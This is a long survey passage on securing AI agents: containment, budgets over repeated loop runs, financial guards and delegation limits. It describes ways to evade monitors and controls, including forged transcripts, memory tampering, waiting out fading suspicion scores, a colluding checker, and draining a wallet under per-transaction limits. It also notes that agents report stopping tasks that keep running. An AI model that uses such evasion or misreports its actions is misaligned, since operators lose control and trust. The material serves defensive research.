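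All four runtimes put trusted and untrusted text into the same model context. They also check file access and process incoming text at the same privilege level. An attacker who takes over the message-handling code may therefore also switch off the file check, which violates Anderson's requirement that the check be tamper-proof. IronClaw and NemoClaw share this weakness even though both designs emphasise security.

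Pirch and colleagues found that several protections failed even against attackers with modest abilities, and that running these agents securely takes detailed knowledge and careful configuration. They also concluded that established operating-system techniques could mitigate many of the weaknesses, although some of the agents' capabilities remain insecure by design.

Coding agents have similar gaps. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues compared 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks with their counterparts in agents. Only 11 carried over intact and 65 were missing, most of them protections. The researchers worked mainly from documentation, source code and earlier research. They then ran 13 experiments on three command-line coding agents to check 25 mechanisms that documentation could not settle, and changed their verdict on only two. That makes the rest of the comparison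 more credible, though the experiments do not measure how often a real attack would succeed.

As described earlier, the shell could write to a path that the file tool had refused. The read-only memory file failed for the same reason. Each check covered one route to the file and left another open. A limit on damage fails in the same way if any route avoids the mechanism that enforces it. AppArmor and Landlock can close this gap because the kernel applies their rules to the write itself, whichever tool requests it.

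Li, Huang and colleagues found other unprotected routes. When the three coding agents resumed a saved session, they accepted a forged transcript entry as a message from the user. Chen and colleagues did not test saved transcripts, so an operator who locked only the files they tested would leave this route open. Sub-agents also inherit their parent's permissions, so giving an untrusted web page to a sub-agent does not reduce what an injected instruction can reach unless the operator restricts the sub-agent separately.

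Stopping an agent can also be unreliable. The identifier for a background task may refer only to a wrapper around the program that does the work, so an agent can report that it has stopped the task while the program keeps running. An operator measuring the containment time c should take the end point from the operating system's list of running processes, because the agent may report the stop too early.

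## LoopHarness: a cap on unauthorised actions across many runs

A false line that an attacker plants in an agent's memory can outlast the session, but most safeguards start afresh with each task. This matters more as agents work in loops, where a person sets one goal and the agent then finds tasks in issue trackers or message feeds, carries them out, records what it learned and starts the next run unsupervised. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Does Not Compose*, point out that the usual safeguards reset their violation counts, suspicion levels and permissions after every run. The attacker's progress survives because the loop is designed to keep the memory and task queue between runs.

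*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) also describes guardrails and data-leak classifiers as judging each message alone, with no memory of earlier sessions. In *AgentCanary* (2026), a set of security tests for agents, attacks spread over several sessions in harmless-looking steps did more damage than any other kind except poisoned skills (skills are add-on instructions that extend an agent).

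Wu and colleagues built LoopHarness, which surrounds an agent and keeps its safety state from one run to the next. They prove a limit on the expected number of unauthorised irreversible actions, however many times the agent runs. Part of that limit holds even if every model-based check misses the attack.

### How failures add up

Let p be the probability that an attack gets past the safeguards in one run. If the runs fail independently, the probability of at least one failure in N runs is

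1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With p at 5%, this reaches 51% after 14 runs and 99% after 100. The independence assumption matters a lot, because a fixed filter that blocks a piece of text once will block it every time, so repeating the attack gains nothing. Wu and colleagues show that the formula still gives a lower bound without independence if the risk is at least p in every run, whatever happened in earlier runs. That is a much stronger condition than an average failure rate of 5%.

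In tests, an attacker's chance of success rises with repeated attempts, but more slowly than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan in which a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100, whereas independent attempts would have reached 38% and 99%. For the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives 3.1% for one attempt and 20.0% within 15, whereas independent attempts would have reached 38%. The rise is probably slower because some attacks suit a model's weaknesses and others hardly ever work, however often the attacker tries them.

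The same article puts Claude Opus 5 at 2.0% within 15 attempts, so a more robust model can delay the problem considerably. The rate of compounding also depends on how the attacker varies the attempts. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) found that attempts on a small open model were close to independent, but less so when the attacker repeated the same prompt. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that near-copies, fresh samples and adaptive attacks produce different curves. An operator therefore can't work out the risk over 100 runs from a single-attempt rate alone.

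### Identical observations and fading suspicion

A safeguard that remembers earlier runs is an obvious remedy, but Wu and colleagues prove two results that limit how much memory can achieve.

The first concerns what the monitor can see. Let Vᵢ be everything it observes in run i, including any memory the agent recalls. Suppose an attack and a matching piece of normal work produce the whole sequence V₁, …, V_N with the same probabilities. An alarm depends only on what the monitor observes (and perhaps on random choices of its own), so

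P(alarm during the attack) = P(alarm during the normal work)

To catch 90% of such attacks, the monitor would have to flag 90% of the matching normal work. A more capable model would not help, and neither would storing the old transcripts, because the transcripts would also look the same in both cases. This is a more general form of the problem with an agent's memory files, where the kernel recorded the same kind of write whether the account number was true or false.

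Evidence from outside those observations can separate the two cases. For example, a reviewer might reject a request to delete some records, and the request might return a week later with a genuine signed approval. Everything in the second run would look proper, but a ledger of past rejections would show that the approval predates the rejection and is no longer valid.

The proof is short because it assumes a strict condition. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that resetting a monitor does not by itself make the two sequences identical. For example, if an attacker hides a harmful instruction in fragments across several runs, the monitor may observe all the fragments together when the agent recalls them. The result explains why detecting some attacks requires a new source of evidence, but it does not show how common those attacks are.

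The second result concerns risk scores that fade. Let rᵢ be the evidence of attack in run i and γ the fraction of the old score that survives each run. The stored score is

Ξᵢ = max(rᵢ, γ Ξᵢ₋₁)

Suppose the system blocks risky tasks while Ξ is at or above a threshold θ. After evidence of size ρ, an attacker who does nothing suspicious for k runs faces a score of γᵏρ. The block lifts after

k* = ⌊ln(ρ/θ) / ln(1/γ)⌋ + 1

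runs, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With ρ = 0.8, θ = 0.5 and γ = 0.7, the score falls to 0.56 after one run and 0.392 after two, so k* is 2. Slower fading only lengthens the wait. At γ = 0.99 the attacker has to wait 47 runs, about two days if the loop runs hourly. Since k* doesn't depend on how long the loop operates, a patient attacker in a long-running loop can wait, try again and wait once more.

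LoopHarness therefore stops the score from fading once certain rules detect a violation. From then on, γ equals 1, so waiting no longer lifts the block.

### Five components and the order in which they act

LoopHarness works outside the agent's existing safeguards, so an operator can keep those in place. Five components retain their state between runs: an intake monitor for new tasks, a memory guard, a risk score, an arbiter that judges results, and a governor that enforces budgets. Each run follows the same order:

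1. The memory guard checks the agent's stored memory and the saved counters for tampering.
2. The intake monitor admits a limited number of tasks and rejects those outside the goal.
3. The agent carries out the tasks with its current privileges. After each one, the governor updates its count of suspect irreversible actions and stops the loop if the budget has run out.
4. The arbiter decides whether to accept the outcome.
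5. The memory guard stores a summary if the arbiter accepted, and LoopHarness updates the risk score once.
6. The governor either halts the loop or saves the counters and lets the next run begin.

The intake monitor blocks any task whose declared scope exceeds the goal or whose claimed trust level is higher than its channel supports. A task that a reviewer has rejected needs an approval issued after the rejection. A single signed approval must cover both the action and its destination, so an attacker cannot combine parts of two approvals.

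Each entry in the memory log carries a keyed hash that also covers the previous entry's hash, much as a TPM register chains its measurements. The chain reveals changes that bypassed the guard, but not whether an entry was true when it was written. The guard therefore also records a trust level for each entry. It can lower that level automatically but needs a signed authorisation to raise it, and it returns only trusted entries to the agent.

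Only evidence of an attack raises the risk score. A legitimate deletion does not restrict later runs, even if it has a large impact or a reviewing model is unsure about it. Otherwise, ordinary high-impact work would gradually lock the agent down. Even a high score fades over time unless a rule recognises a violation, such as a forged source or altered memory. An attacker who raises suspicion without breaking any of these rules can therefore still wait for the score to fall.

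The arbiter starts with rules that need no model, such as one that detects when a claimed result contradicts the record of what the tools did. It may then make one call per run to a language model, normally a different one from the agent's. The governor lowers the agent's privileges in steps as the risk score rises, and it halts the loop and alerts the operator when a limit is reached. Restoring an old copy of the memory doesn't restore the governor's old counters, so an attacker cannot regain budget that way.

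### The theorem

Whether an action is unauthorised depends on what the operator wants, which no program can observe directly. LoopHarness therefore substitutes four conditions: the action must have a valid permission token, stay within the declared scope, come from a task whose source has authority, and fall under the contract for the goal. A *visible* violation fails at least one of these conditions, while an *invisible* violation passes all four even though the operator would have refused the action.

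Let U be the number of unauthorised irreversible actions in one episode, meaning all the runs under one goal until the loop ends. Wu and colleagues prove that its expected value satisfies

E[U] ≤ B + m − 1 + m/δ

- **B** is the governor's budget. The loop halts when the count of suspect irreversible actions reaches B. All visible violations count, as do other irreversible actions that coincide with evidence of an attack.
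- **m** is the largest number of irreversible actions possible in one run. No more than m can occur between two budget checks.
- **δ** is the lowest probability, over all circumstances, that the arbiter flags a run containing an invisible violation.

The proof assumes that every irreversible action passes through one gate that counts it, that the counter never goes down during an episode, that every flag halts the loop, and that δ is above zero.

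When the loop passes its last budget check before halting, the count of visible violations is at most B − 1, and at most m more actions can occur before the next check. The total is therefore certain not to exceed B − 1 + m, whatever the attacker does.

Each run that contains an invisible violation has a probability of at least δ of ending the loop. The expected number of such runs is therefore at most 1/δ, just as a coin that lands heads with probability δ takes an average of 1/δ tosses to land heads. Each of these runs contributes at most m actions, so the expected total is at most m/δ.

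With B = 3 and m = 2, the limits are:

| δ | Visible violations, at most | Invisible violations, expected at most | Expected total, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 20 | 24 |
| 0.01 | 4 | 200 | 204 |
| 0 | 4 | No limit | No limit |

If the model-based checker fails completely, only the limit of four remains, and it covers only violations that a rule can recognise. The totals in the last column are averages over many episodes, so a single episode can exceed them. For δ = 0.1, the theorem allows a probability of up to 9.8% that an episode has 46 or more invisible violations.

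The visible part of the limit resembles the after-the-fact budget in AEGIS. The governor counts past actions, and m − 1 is the overshoot before it reacts. Checking the budget after every action would reduce m to 1 in that part and remove the overshoot. All four conditions seem to concern facts available before the action, so in principle a checkpoint could refuse every visible violation.

The counters reset at the start of each episode, like the per-job budget in AEGIS, so 30 episodes with the figures above could allow 120 visible violations. The operator has to decide what carries over between episodes.

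### What the detection floor leaves open

The last term depends on δ, which has to hold for the attack the arbiter is worst at catching. An arbiter that catches 99% of attacks on average but never catches one particular kind has a δ of zero. An invoice with an altered account number may be an attack of that kind. The payment could satisfy all four conditions if the supplier and the amount are within the agent's authority, and the arbiter might have no independent record of the correct number.

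If a run with an invisible violation looks identical to normal work, the arbiter flags both equally often, so δ cannot exceed its false-alarm rate for that work. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per run and m = 2, the last term is at least 200. Raising the false-alarm rate would lower the bound, but the loop would halt on harmless work more often.

Wu and colleagues argue that invisible violations are under the operator's control, because they lie in the gap between what the operator declared and what the operator meant. Narrowing the declared scope makes some of these violations visible, and the firm limit then covers them. Wu and colleagues do not claim that anyone can close the gap entirely. A narrower scope also makes the agent refuse more legitimate work, and few operators can list every payment or message they would object to.

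The theorem also counts actions regardless of severity. Four unauthorised actions might be four unwanted calendar invitations or four large bank transfers. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) compares a cancelled draft order, a completed order and a signed long-term contract. Counting each as one unit is unsafe if it underestimates the contract, and unworkable if it treats every draft as a contract. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler instead measure each action by the loss that would remain after any attempt to reverse it, which leads to caps set in money.

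*CASEL* (2026) weights actions by consequence in another way. It adds up an estimate of the expected harm from each action the agent takes directly, and blocks direct execution when the total would exceed a budget. This keeps the total expected harm from those actions within the budget, but only if every estimate is at least as high as the true expected harm, so estimates that are merely right on average are not enough. Counting actions avoids the need for these estimates but ignores how serious each action is.

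### Testing the components

Wu and colleagues took 200 harmless tasks from Agent-SafetyBench, a public benchmark with simulated tools. They built five attacks around each task, making 1,000 attack episodes of ten runs each. Every attack violated a rule about the loop's records or history, but contained no injected instruction or suspicious destination. Each attack also had a clean twin in which the same task was legitimate.

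Attacks succeeded 88.4% to 97.6% of the time against the five baseline configurations, and 0.1% of the time against LoopHarness. LoopHarness completed 96.9% of the clean target tasks, compared with 97.4% for an agent with no defence. The table shows the results for each attack with all five components and without the one designed to stop it.

| Attack | Component removed | Success with all five | Success without it |
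|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected work returns with an old approval | Intake monitor | 0.0% | 97.5% |
| Someone alters stored memory after a crash | Memory guard | 0.0% | 96.0% |
| A claimed result contradicts the tool record | Arbiter | 0.0% | 97.5% |
| A risky task waits until an earlier warning has faded | Risk score | 0.0% | 97.0% |
| A completed task comes back a second time | Governor | 0.5% | 97.0% |

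With no defence, 97.6% of the attacks succeeded and the agent completed 97.4% of the clean tasks. The rates are close because every attack targets an ordinary task that the agent usually completes, and that task is a violation only because of a record outside it. The attack success rate was 97.6% for four of the five baselines, including one with the complete set of single-run safeguards. The experiment shows that safeguards cannot enforce rules about records they don't have, but not that they are poor at resisting injected instructions.

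As with AEGIS, the test matched each attack to a component, so it is weak evidence about attacks that no component was designed to stop. The 200 tasks also included some from the set used for tuning. The test used one random seed and one assignment of models, with DeepSeek's deepseek-chat as the agent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the arbiter's checker.

The experimenters had not predicted that, without the governor, the attack that waits for a warning to fade would also succeed 97.0% of the time. The risk score still reflected the warning, but nothing acted on it.

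A separate test of that attack changed only the rule for updating the risk score. Under the three rules, the score reset, lost 30% per run or stopped fading. The test used the values from the earlier example, including a warning of 0.8 and a threshold of 0.5.

| Rule for the score | Attack success after 1 quiet run | After 2 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset after every run | 97.5% | 95.5% | 97.5% |
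| Keep 70% per run | 0.0% | 97.0% | 97.5% |
| Stop fading | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The fading score went from blocking every attack to blocking none between the first and second quiet runs, as the formula predicts. This is the cleanest experiment in the study because nothing else in the episodes changed.

A second set of attacks tried to steal data and did leave evidence within individual runs. On tasks not used for tuning, the single-run safeguards let through 2.9% of attacks in episodes of 5 runs and 6.2% in episodes of 10 or 20. The rate did not rise between 10 and 20 runs, although the independence formula suggests it would. LoopHarness let none through at any length. Each length had 485 attack episodes, but they came from only 97 tasks, so they provide less evidence than 485 unrelated tests would.

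### A colluding checker, a red team and a stuck loop

To test a compromised checker, the experimenters gave the arbiter's checking role to the same model that ran the agent. Attack success on the five record-based attacks stayed at 0.1%, which supports the claim that rules, not the model, stop visible violations. But clean completion fell from 96.9% to 92.9%, so a poor checker can reduce task completion even when attacks don't succeed more often. The system failed to complete 43 target tasks that it had completed before, and in 42 of those cases the arbiter halted the loop before the agent reached the task.

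The red team knew the full design. It tried 18 combinations of three tactics: hiding the signs that trigger rules, spacing out the attempts, and changing the delivery channel. None completed the planned data theft. LoopHarness mitigated at least 50.8% of attempts for every combination, or 39.2% when the checker was the agent's own model.

It would be a mistake to use 0.508 as δ in the theorem, because the red team measured the share of attempted attacks that LoopHarness mitigated, whereas δ concerns only runs that contain an invisible violation. Testing eighteen combinations also can't establish a minimum over every possible attack, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. The theorem therefore gives a finite limit only on the assumption that δ is above zero, and no experiment has yet measured δ.

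Stopping the score from fading also creates a weakness. In another test, the attacker tried only to trigger the permanent warning, not to steal anything. LoopHarness then completed all the tasks in 0% of episodes, compared with 100% for the single-run safeguards. The governor and the memory guard recorded no halts in these episodes, so neither would have alerted the operator.

Operators need a way to clear false warnings, which LoopHarness lacks. Wu and colleagues suggest an authenticated clearance that applies only to the affected task or permission. This clearance would become part of the trusted computing base, since an attacker who forged it could clear a warning immediately instead of waiting.

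### How many attempts to allow

LoopHarness limits the number of harmful actions. An operator can also limit the number of attempts an agent makes at a task, and Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, shows how to calculate such a limit from estimated risks. In Bouke's model, each attempt can end the task in one of four ways, with these probabilities:

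- s, the agent completes the task within its approved limits.
- g, the agent stops safely or asks a person for help.
- e, the agent escapes its scope, which means that an action outside the approved limits takes effect.
- d, an outside monitor stops the agent.

Otherwise the agent tries again. These outcomes compete, since an agent that finishes or stops early has fewer chances to escape. Let h = s + g + e + d. If the probabilities stay constant, the probability of an escape within K attempts is

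F(K) = (e/h) × [1 − (1 − h)ᴷ]

As K grows, this approaches e/h, the share of endings that are escapes. If the operator tolerates a risk of at most ε, and ε is below e/h, the largest permissible budget is

K_max = ⌊ln(1 − εh/e) / ln(1 − h)⌋

If ε is e/h or higher, the model sets no limit on the number of attempts.

In an invented example, s = 0.10, g = 0.05, e = 0.01 and d = 0.04, so h = 0.20, and the operator tolerates a 3% risk. The formula gives 4.1, which rounds down to four attempts. Four attempts carry a risk of 2.95%, and five carry a risk of 3.36%. The next table shows the results of changing one estimate at a time.

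| Case | e | h | Attempts allowed at 3% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimates | 0.01 | 0.20 | 4 |
| The monitor never stops the agent | 0.01 | 0.16 | 3 |
| Escapes are twice as likely | 0.02 | 0.21 | 1 |

Losing the monitor reduces the number of allowed attempts by only one in this example, because the agent usually finishes or stops by itself. An error in e matters more. An operator who allowed four attempts when the true value of e was 0.02 would face a risk of 5.8%, nearly twice the tolerance.

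The limit on visible violations in LoopHarness needs no such estimates. The operator chooses B, the system enforces m, and the limit follows if the counting works. Bouke describes K_max as conditional on the model and "not a guarantee", and K_max limits the probability of an escape but not the harm that follows. The two limits can work together, with K_max reducing the chance of a first violation and B limiting how many visible ones can follow.

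Running several agents raises the risk again. If 50 agents each have a 2.95% chance of escaping and behave independently, the chance that at least one escapes is about 78%. Agents that share a model or an environment may fail together, in which case the chance could be as low as 2.95%. The chance could also be higher than 78%, depending on how the agents' failures are related.

Bouke separates e into two factors, e = a × b, where a is the probability that the agent attempts something outside its scope and b is the probability that the environment lets the attempt succeed. Training may reduce a, while isolation and narrow permissions reduce b. Halving either factor halves e. To estimate the factors separately, an operator needs logs that record blocked attempts as well as successful ones.

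Such logs are rare. Bouke examined 102 evaluations of agent safety published between January 2025 and September 2026, and none reported everything needed to estimate the full model. Only 23 even partly distinguished blocked attempts from successful ones, and 79 did not separate running out of attempts from failing the task. Ninety did not state whether the agent knew its budget. An agent that knows it is on its last attempt may behave differently from one that does not, so an operator who measures these probabilities with a budget of 10 cannot assume they hold for a budget of 50.

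## Budgets for agents that pay, trade and delegate

LoopHarness counts unauthorised actions whatever their size. For agents that handle money, an operator can set the limit in dollars instead. The operator then has to decide what to count, because what an agent pays can differ widely from what its owner loses.

### A rule for every transaction

Some agents control a wallet on a blockchain, a shared ledger on which nobody can normally reverse a completed payment. *Proof-Gated Signing* (Ghosh, 2026) takes the signing key away from such an agent. The agent can only propose a transaction, and a separate program, the guard, signs it or refuses. The design assumes that the agent may propose anything, because an attacker may have written what the agent reads.

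The guard first runs the proposed transaction on a copy of the blockchain and records how the wallet's holdings change. From this it calculates two amounts. The unexplained loss, L, is the value that leaves the wallet, minus the value that comes in and minus any payments to approved payees. The outflow, V, is the value that leaves, again without those payments. The rule for each transaction is

L ≤ sV + f

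In the tests, s was 3% and f was $25. An agent that swaps $15,000 of one currency for another may therefore lose up to $475 to fees and a poor price. A further rule applies to the whole session:

W + L ≤ B

Here W is the loss so far in the session and B is the session budget, which was $5,000.

Both rules must hold for every price within 0.5% of the quoted one. The guard checks this with a solver, a program that either finds values that break a formula or proves that none exist. If the solver finds prices that break a rule, the guard refuses the transaction and reports those prices to the agent.

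The blockchain can still change between the check and the transaction. An attacker might trade just ahead of a swap to worsen its price, or replace the code of a contract that the agent is about to use. This gap between check and use also weakens attestation. For transactions, Ghosh closes it by attaching conditions, such as the minimum the wallet must receive and the maximum it may send. The solver proves that any outcome meeting the conditions also obeys both rules. The wallet then carries out the transaction and checks the conditions in one indivisible step, and cancels the whole transaction if any condition fails.

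Ghosh tested the guard on 260 scripted scenarios, 140 of them harmful, and compared it with simpler defences:

| Defence | Harmful scenarios prevented | Legitimate scenarios passed | Total gained by attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | $12.18 million |
| List of approved contracts and recipients | 71.4% | 83.3% | $558,000 |
| Guard without attached conditions | 57.9% | 97.5% | $855,000 |
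| Full guard | 93.6% | 97.5% | $42,000 |

Ghosh designed both the guard and the attacks, so 93.6% doesn't estimate how well the guard would do against real attackers. The comparison between the last two rows is more informative, because only the attached conditions differ. In 50 scenarios, the attacker changed the blockchain after the check. The guard without conditions missed all 50, while the attacker gained nothing in any of them against the full guard.

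A language model that reviewed transactions was worse at catching attacks that replace a contract's code when it had more information. It approved two of five such attacks, but approved all five when it could also see a simulation run before the replacement. Five cases is a small sample, but a plausible explanation is that the simulation misled the model by accurately describing a state that no longer existed.

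An audit found that the first draft of the guard miscounted payments. Some digital currencies deduct a fee, set by the issuer, from each transfer. The draft credited the amount the agent intended to pay, so an issuer could keep part of a payment without the guard recording any loss. Ghosh corrected this and wrote ten attacks in which the fee rises sharply after the check. The wallet sent the right amount each time, but the payee would have received only 10% to 70% of it. The full guard stopped all ten attacks because it also checks the amount the payee receives, and all ten succeeded when the guard ran without checking the amount received.

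### A drain that obeys the rule

In all nine attacks that the full guard failed to prevent, the attacker ran an exchange pool that paid 98.5% of a fair quote and got the agent to use it 20 to 30 times. Each swap lost about 1.8%, which the rule for single transactions allows.

In an invented example, each swap sells $15,000 and brings back $14,730, a loss of $270. At the worst prices in the 0.5% band, the loss would be $419, still below the limit. After 17 swaps, the wallet has lost $4,590. The guard refuses the next swap because another loss of $419 would bring the total to $5,009.

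In Ghosh's tests, the session budget limited the attacker's gain to between $4,530 and $4,760, compared with $5,700 to $10,800 without the guard. A tenth variant gained nothing because its first swap already lost too much. The comparison understates the budget's value because the script stopped after at most 30 swaps. The test wallet held about $1.85 million, so an unguarded agent could have kept losing money for much longer.

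The budget did not depend on anyone recognising these swaps as an attack. In the damage formula, B acts as the cap C and holds however long the detection delay T is.

The owner can lose more than the $5,000 session budget, because the budget covers only what the guard counts as loss. A payment to an approved payee does not count against the budget, even if the invoice behind it is false. The guard caps these payments separately, and in the tests the caps were $20,000 for one payee and $10,000 for another. The guard also does not cover assets it cannot price, or permissions that an owner grants by signing a message outside the blockchain.

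### Refused trades and new sessions

The guard refused three of the 120 legitimate scenarios. All three were swaps of $100,000 to $117,000 that cost between 2.2% and 2.6%, which is below the 3% limit. The allowance for uncertain prices explains the refusals. For a large swap, the fraction x of the value that comes back has to satisfy

0.995x ≥ 0.97 × 1.005

which means that x must be at least 0.98. The nominal 3% limit therefore works as a limit of about 2%.

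Any threshold strict enough to stop the drain would also have refused some legitimate trades that the guard correctly accepted. The attacker's swaps cost about 1.8%, and similar large legitimate swaps cost between 1.1% and 1.9%.

Ordinary trading also uses up the session budget, because fees and price changes count as losses. Ghosh ran five sessions of 40 random legitimate transactions each, and 183 of the 200 passed. The budget caused nine refusals, which occurred in three of the sessions after 23 to 31 transactions. The guard also refused four large swaps, and the remaining four transactions would have failed anyway. When prices in the simulated market drifted away from the guard's reference prices, only 155 transactions passed.

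Ghosh suggests making the budget grow with trading volume. That would help a busy trader, but an attacker who can make the agent trade could then enlarge the budget.

Each new session brings a new budget. If the guard starts a session every day, an attacker who goes unnoticed for 30 days could take up to $150,000 without breaking the session rule. An operator can limit this with a second budget that covers a longer period and survives restarts. The agent must also be unable to start sessions, or it could renew its own budget.

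### APEX: a short proof about spending

Counting payments is simpler than estimating losses. *APEX* (Uddin, Mouzam and colleagues, 2026) applies a spending budget to agents that buy data from online services one request at a time. The service answers an unpaid request with a price, and the agent pays and receives a token that unlocks the data once. Before recording a payment, the payment service checks that the payment is at most $10 and would not bring the day's total above $100.

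Spending stays within the budget whatever the agent requests. Let S be the amount accepted so far that day, c the next payment and B the budget. The service accepts the payment only if S + c ≤ B, and S + c then becomes the new total. The total starts at zero and no accepted payment can take it above B, so it never exceeds B.

The proof assumes that every payment goes through the check. The test system does not guarantee this, because each request specifies a policy mode and two of the three modes ignore the budget. An agent that can set the mode can switch off its own limit. Another command clears the ledger, including the record of the day's spending. Both features exist for running experiments, and anyone who builds on the code would have to prevent the agent from using them.

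As with the budget in *Bounded Agents*, the check and the recording have to be a single step. Uddin and colleagues describe the check first and then a database transaction that records the payment. If another payment can be checked between these steps, two $10 payments may both be approved against a recorded total of $90, bringing the day's spending to $110. More simultaneous payments would raise it further.

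The tests used simulated payments on one machine. In the basic scenario an agent attempted 20 purchases, and the service accepted ten and refused ten. Over six scenarios the agent spent $400 with the budget and $550 without it, but the saving depends on how many purchases the script attempted. None of the scenarios involved simultaneous payments, so the results support the proof only for payments that arrive one after another. The scenario for expired tokens used each token while it was still valid, so it did not test whether the service rejects an expired one.

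Uddin and colleagues say that the daily budget also limits the monetary damage in each period. That is reasonable for data purchases, which create no further debt, but some trades can cost far more than the agent paid to enter them.

### Why capping the price does not cap the loss

An option is a contract that lets its buyer trade 100 shares at a fixed price, called the strike, until a set date. A call is a right to buy the shares and a put is a right to sell them. The buyer pays a premium and can lose no more than that. The seller collects the premium but has to honour the contract, which can lead to a large loss.

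The table shows four positions, each with a premium of $1 per share. For the spread, the $1 is what remains after paying for the protective put.

| Position | Cash at the start | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Buy a call | Pays $100 | $100 |
| Sell a put at a strike of $100 and buy one at $95 | Receives $100 | $400 |
| Sell only the put at $100 | Receives $100 | $9,900 |
| Sell a call without owning the shares | Receives $100 | No limit |

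In the second row, the put at $95 protects the seller. If the shares become worthless, the seller has to buy them at $100 each but can sell them at $95 and has already received $1, so the loss is $4 a share, or $400. Without that put, the loss is $99 a share. The possible loss on a sold call is unlimited because a share price can keep rising.

A spending cap does not stop any of the three selling positions, since the agent receives money when it opens them. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs*, describe how an attacker could exploit this by telling the agent that protective options reduce its returns. This is true most of the time, and the agent leaves the protection out. A filter for false statements or hidden commands would not flag the message.

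Wang and Saxena scored the documented safeguards of 26 options systems, of which 22 could place orders. Thirteen could incur unlimited losses, including six of the eight interfaces that brokers offer to agents. Seventeen could trade without a mandatory human step, and ten of these could also incur unlimited losses.

Seven of those 17 systems had a confirmation step, but the agent could complete it itself, a setting could remove it, or it was off by default. At the broker tastytrade, for example, an agent has to request a trial run of an order before placing it. The trial returns a token that the same agent can use to place the order. This may catch a careless mistake, but an attacker who controls the agent can have it complete both steps.

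Three of the 13 systems require a person to approve every order, but approval does not limit the loss either. A person who sees an order that brings in a premium may not notice that the protective half is missing.

Ten of the 22 systems that can place orders enforce some limit outside the model before the trade. Only four calculate the largest possible loss and enforce a limit on it. Of the 13 systems that can incur an unlimited loss, four cap order size, but even a small order to sell an uncovered call can lose an unlimited amount.

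These figures describe what the systems' documentation and code allow. Wang and Saxena did not attack running systems, and they found no public report of a real loss from an autonomous options agent. They chose nine of the 26 systems to illustrate different designs, so a finding about half of the sample may not hold for half of all such systems. Eleven of the other 17 could reach an unlimited loss. One person scored some of the systems and language models helped score the rest, but there is no measure of how far independent scorers would agree.

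Comparing an account before and after a trade would not reveal the danger of selling an uncovered call. Ghosh's value rule, applied to the cash in a brokerage account, would count the sale as a $100 gain. The rule works for swaps because both sides of the exchange are complete when the guard compares the balances, but selling an option creates a debt that may appear only weeks later.

Wang and Saxena instead recommend that brokers use an order's terms to calculate its worst possible loss before accepting it. This calculation is exact and does not depend on detecting a manipulated message. The broker should do it for each part of the order as well as the whole, because the sale may go through without the protective purchase. An operator would also need a total across open positions, since 100 spreads that can each lose $400 put $40,000 at risk.

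Some brokers, including Alpaca and Robinhood, do not let agents sell uncovered options. This removes the risk of unlimited loss, but an agent may still sell a put if the account holds enough cash to buy the shares. At a strike of $100 and a premium of $1, that position can also lose $9,900.

### Passing a budget to sub-agents

An agent often delegates work to sub-agents, so its owner also needs to know how its budget limits theirs. In *Bounded Agents*, a system outside the model controls what each sub-agent may do. A sub-agent gets only the permissions that its parent has and its own role requires, and it inherits all of its parent's prohibitions. Its budget cannot exceed its parent's and defaults to 70% of it.

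The budget for damage uses a score from 0 to 1 for each resource. In the system's examples, a calendar entry scores 0.14, a shared document 0.40, a customer's personal record 0.72 and a production database 0.88. An agent can use a resource only if the resource's score fits within the agent's remaining budget. A parent with the full budget of 1 could use all four. Its sub-agent would have 0.7 and could not use the customer record or the database. Two levels further down, the budget is 0.343 and the agent could use only the calendar entry.

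The theorem states that this holds along any chain of delegation:

reach(sub-agent) ⊆ reach(parent)

Here "reach" means the resources that are within an agent's permissions and fit its remaining budget. The proof requires that permissions can only shrink, that the budget ceiling can only fall, and that each sub-agent starts with at least as much of the budget used up as its parent. Under these conditions, an attacker who hijacks a sub-agent can reach only what the parent could already reach.

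Two sub-agents are enough to show that the theorem does not limit their combined spending. Suppose the parent has $1,000 and gives each sub-agent a budget of $700. Each budget is smaller than the parent's, so the theorem holds, but together they can spend $1,400. In general, n sub-agents that each receive a fraction f of the parent's budget P can spend up to

n × f × P

With ten sub-agents and the default fraction, that is $7,000. *Bounded Agents* limits the depth of a delegation chain, but none of its six budget ceilings limits how many sub-agents one parent can have.

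The proof requires a sub-agent to inherit its parent's spending, but does not require the system to charge the sub-agent's spending back to the parent. A parent could therefore use sub-agents at the same time or one after another and still have its own $1,000 at the end.

An operator can fix this by dividing the budget so that the shares add up to no more than the parent has left, but money set aside for a sub-agent that doesn't need it goes unused. Alternatively, all the agents can draw on one shared counter, which the system updates before each action. This uses the budget more efficiently, but one hijacked sub-agent could spend it all and stop the others from working. An implementation could add either arrangement without weakening the theorem.

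The developer ran 99 delegation tests, on chains of two to eight steps, and all had the expected result. Another test, on a simulated bank, inserted the attacker's action directly, as if the model were fully compromised. Attempts to transfer money out succeeded 75% of the time without the system and never with it. The rule that stopped them forbids certain combinations of actions in one session, so the result is good evidence for that rule but little evidence about budgets.

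In separate runs with a different model, the system reduced the share of banking tasks the agent completed from 69% to 59% when a simulated person could approve actions, and to 50% when nobody could. The system checks the type of an action and the resource it uses, but not every detail, so catching a changed account number in an otherwise permitted transfer would require another check.

### Finding limits that nothing enforces

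*Bounded Loops* arrives at the need for a shared counter from a different problem. Its software runs a network of tasks, each with a limited number of attempts. If a later task fails, it can send work back to an earlier one, and the tasks that run again get their attempts back. If every task had its own limit on these repairs, two tasks could keep sending work back to each other, each with repairs apparently left. The software therefore sets one limit, R, for the whole run. If task i has mᵢ attempts, then

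total attempts ≤ (R + 1) × Σ mᵢ

Five tasks with three attempts each and two repairs allow at most 45 attempts. An operator can calculate this maximum before the run starts if the software enforces the limits on both attempts and repairs.

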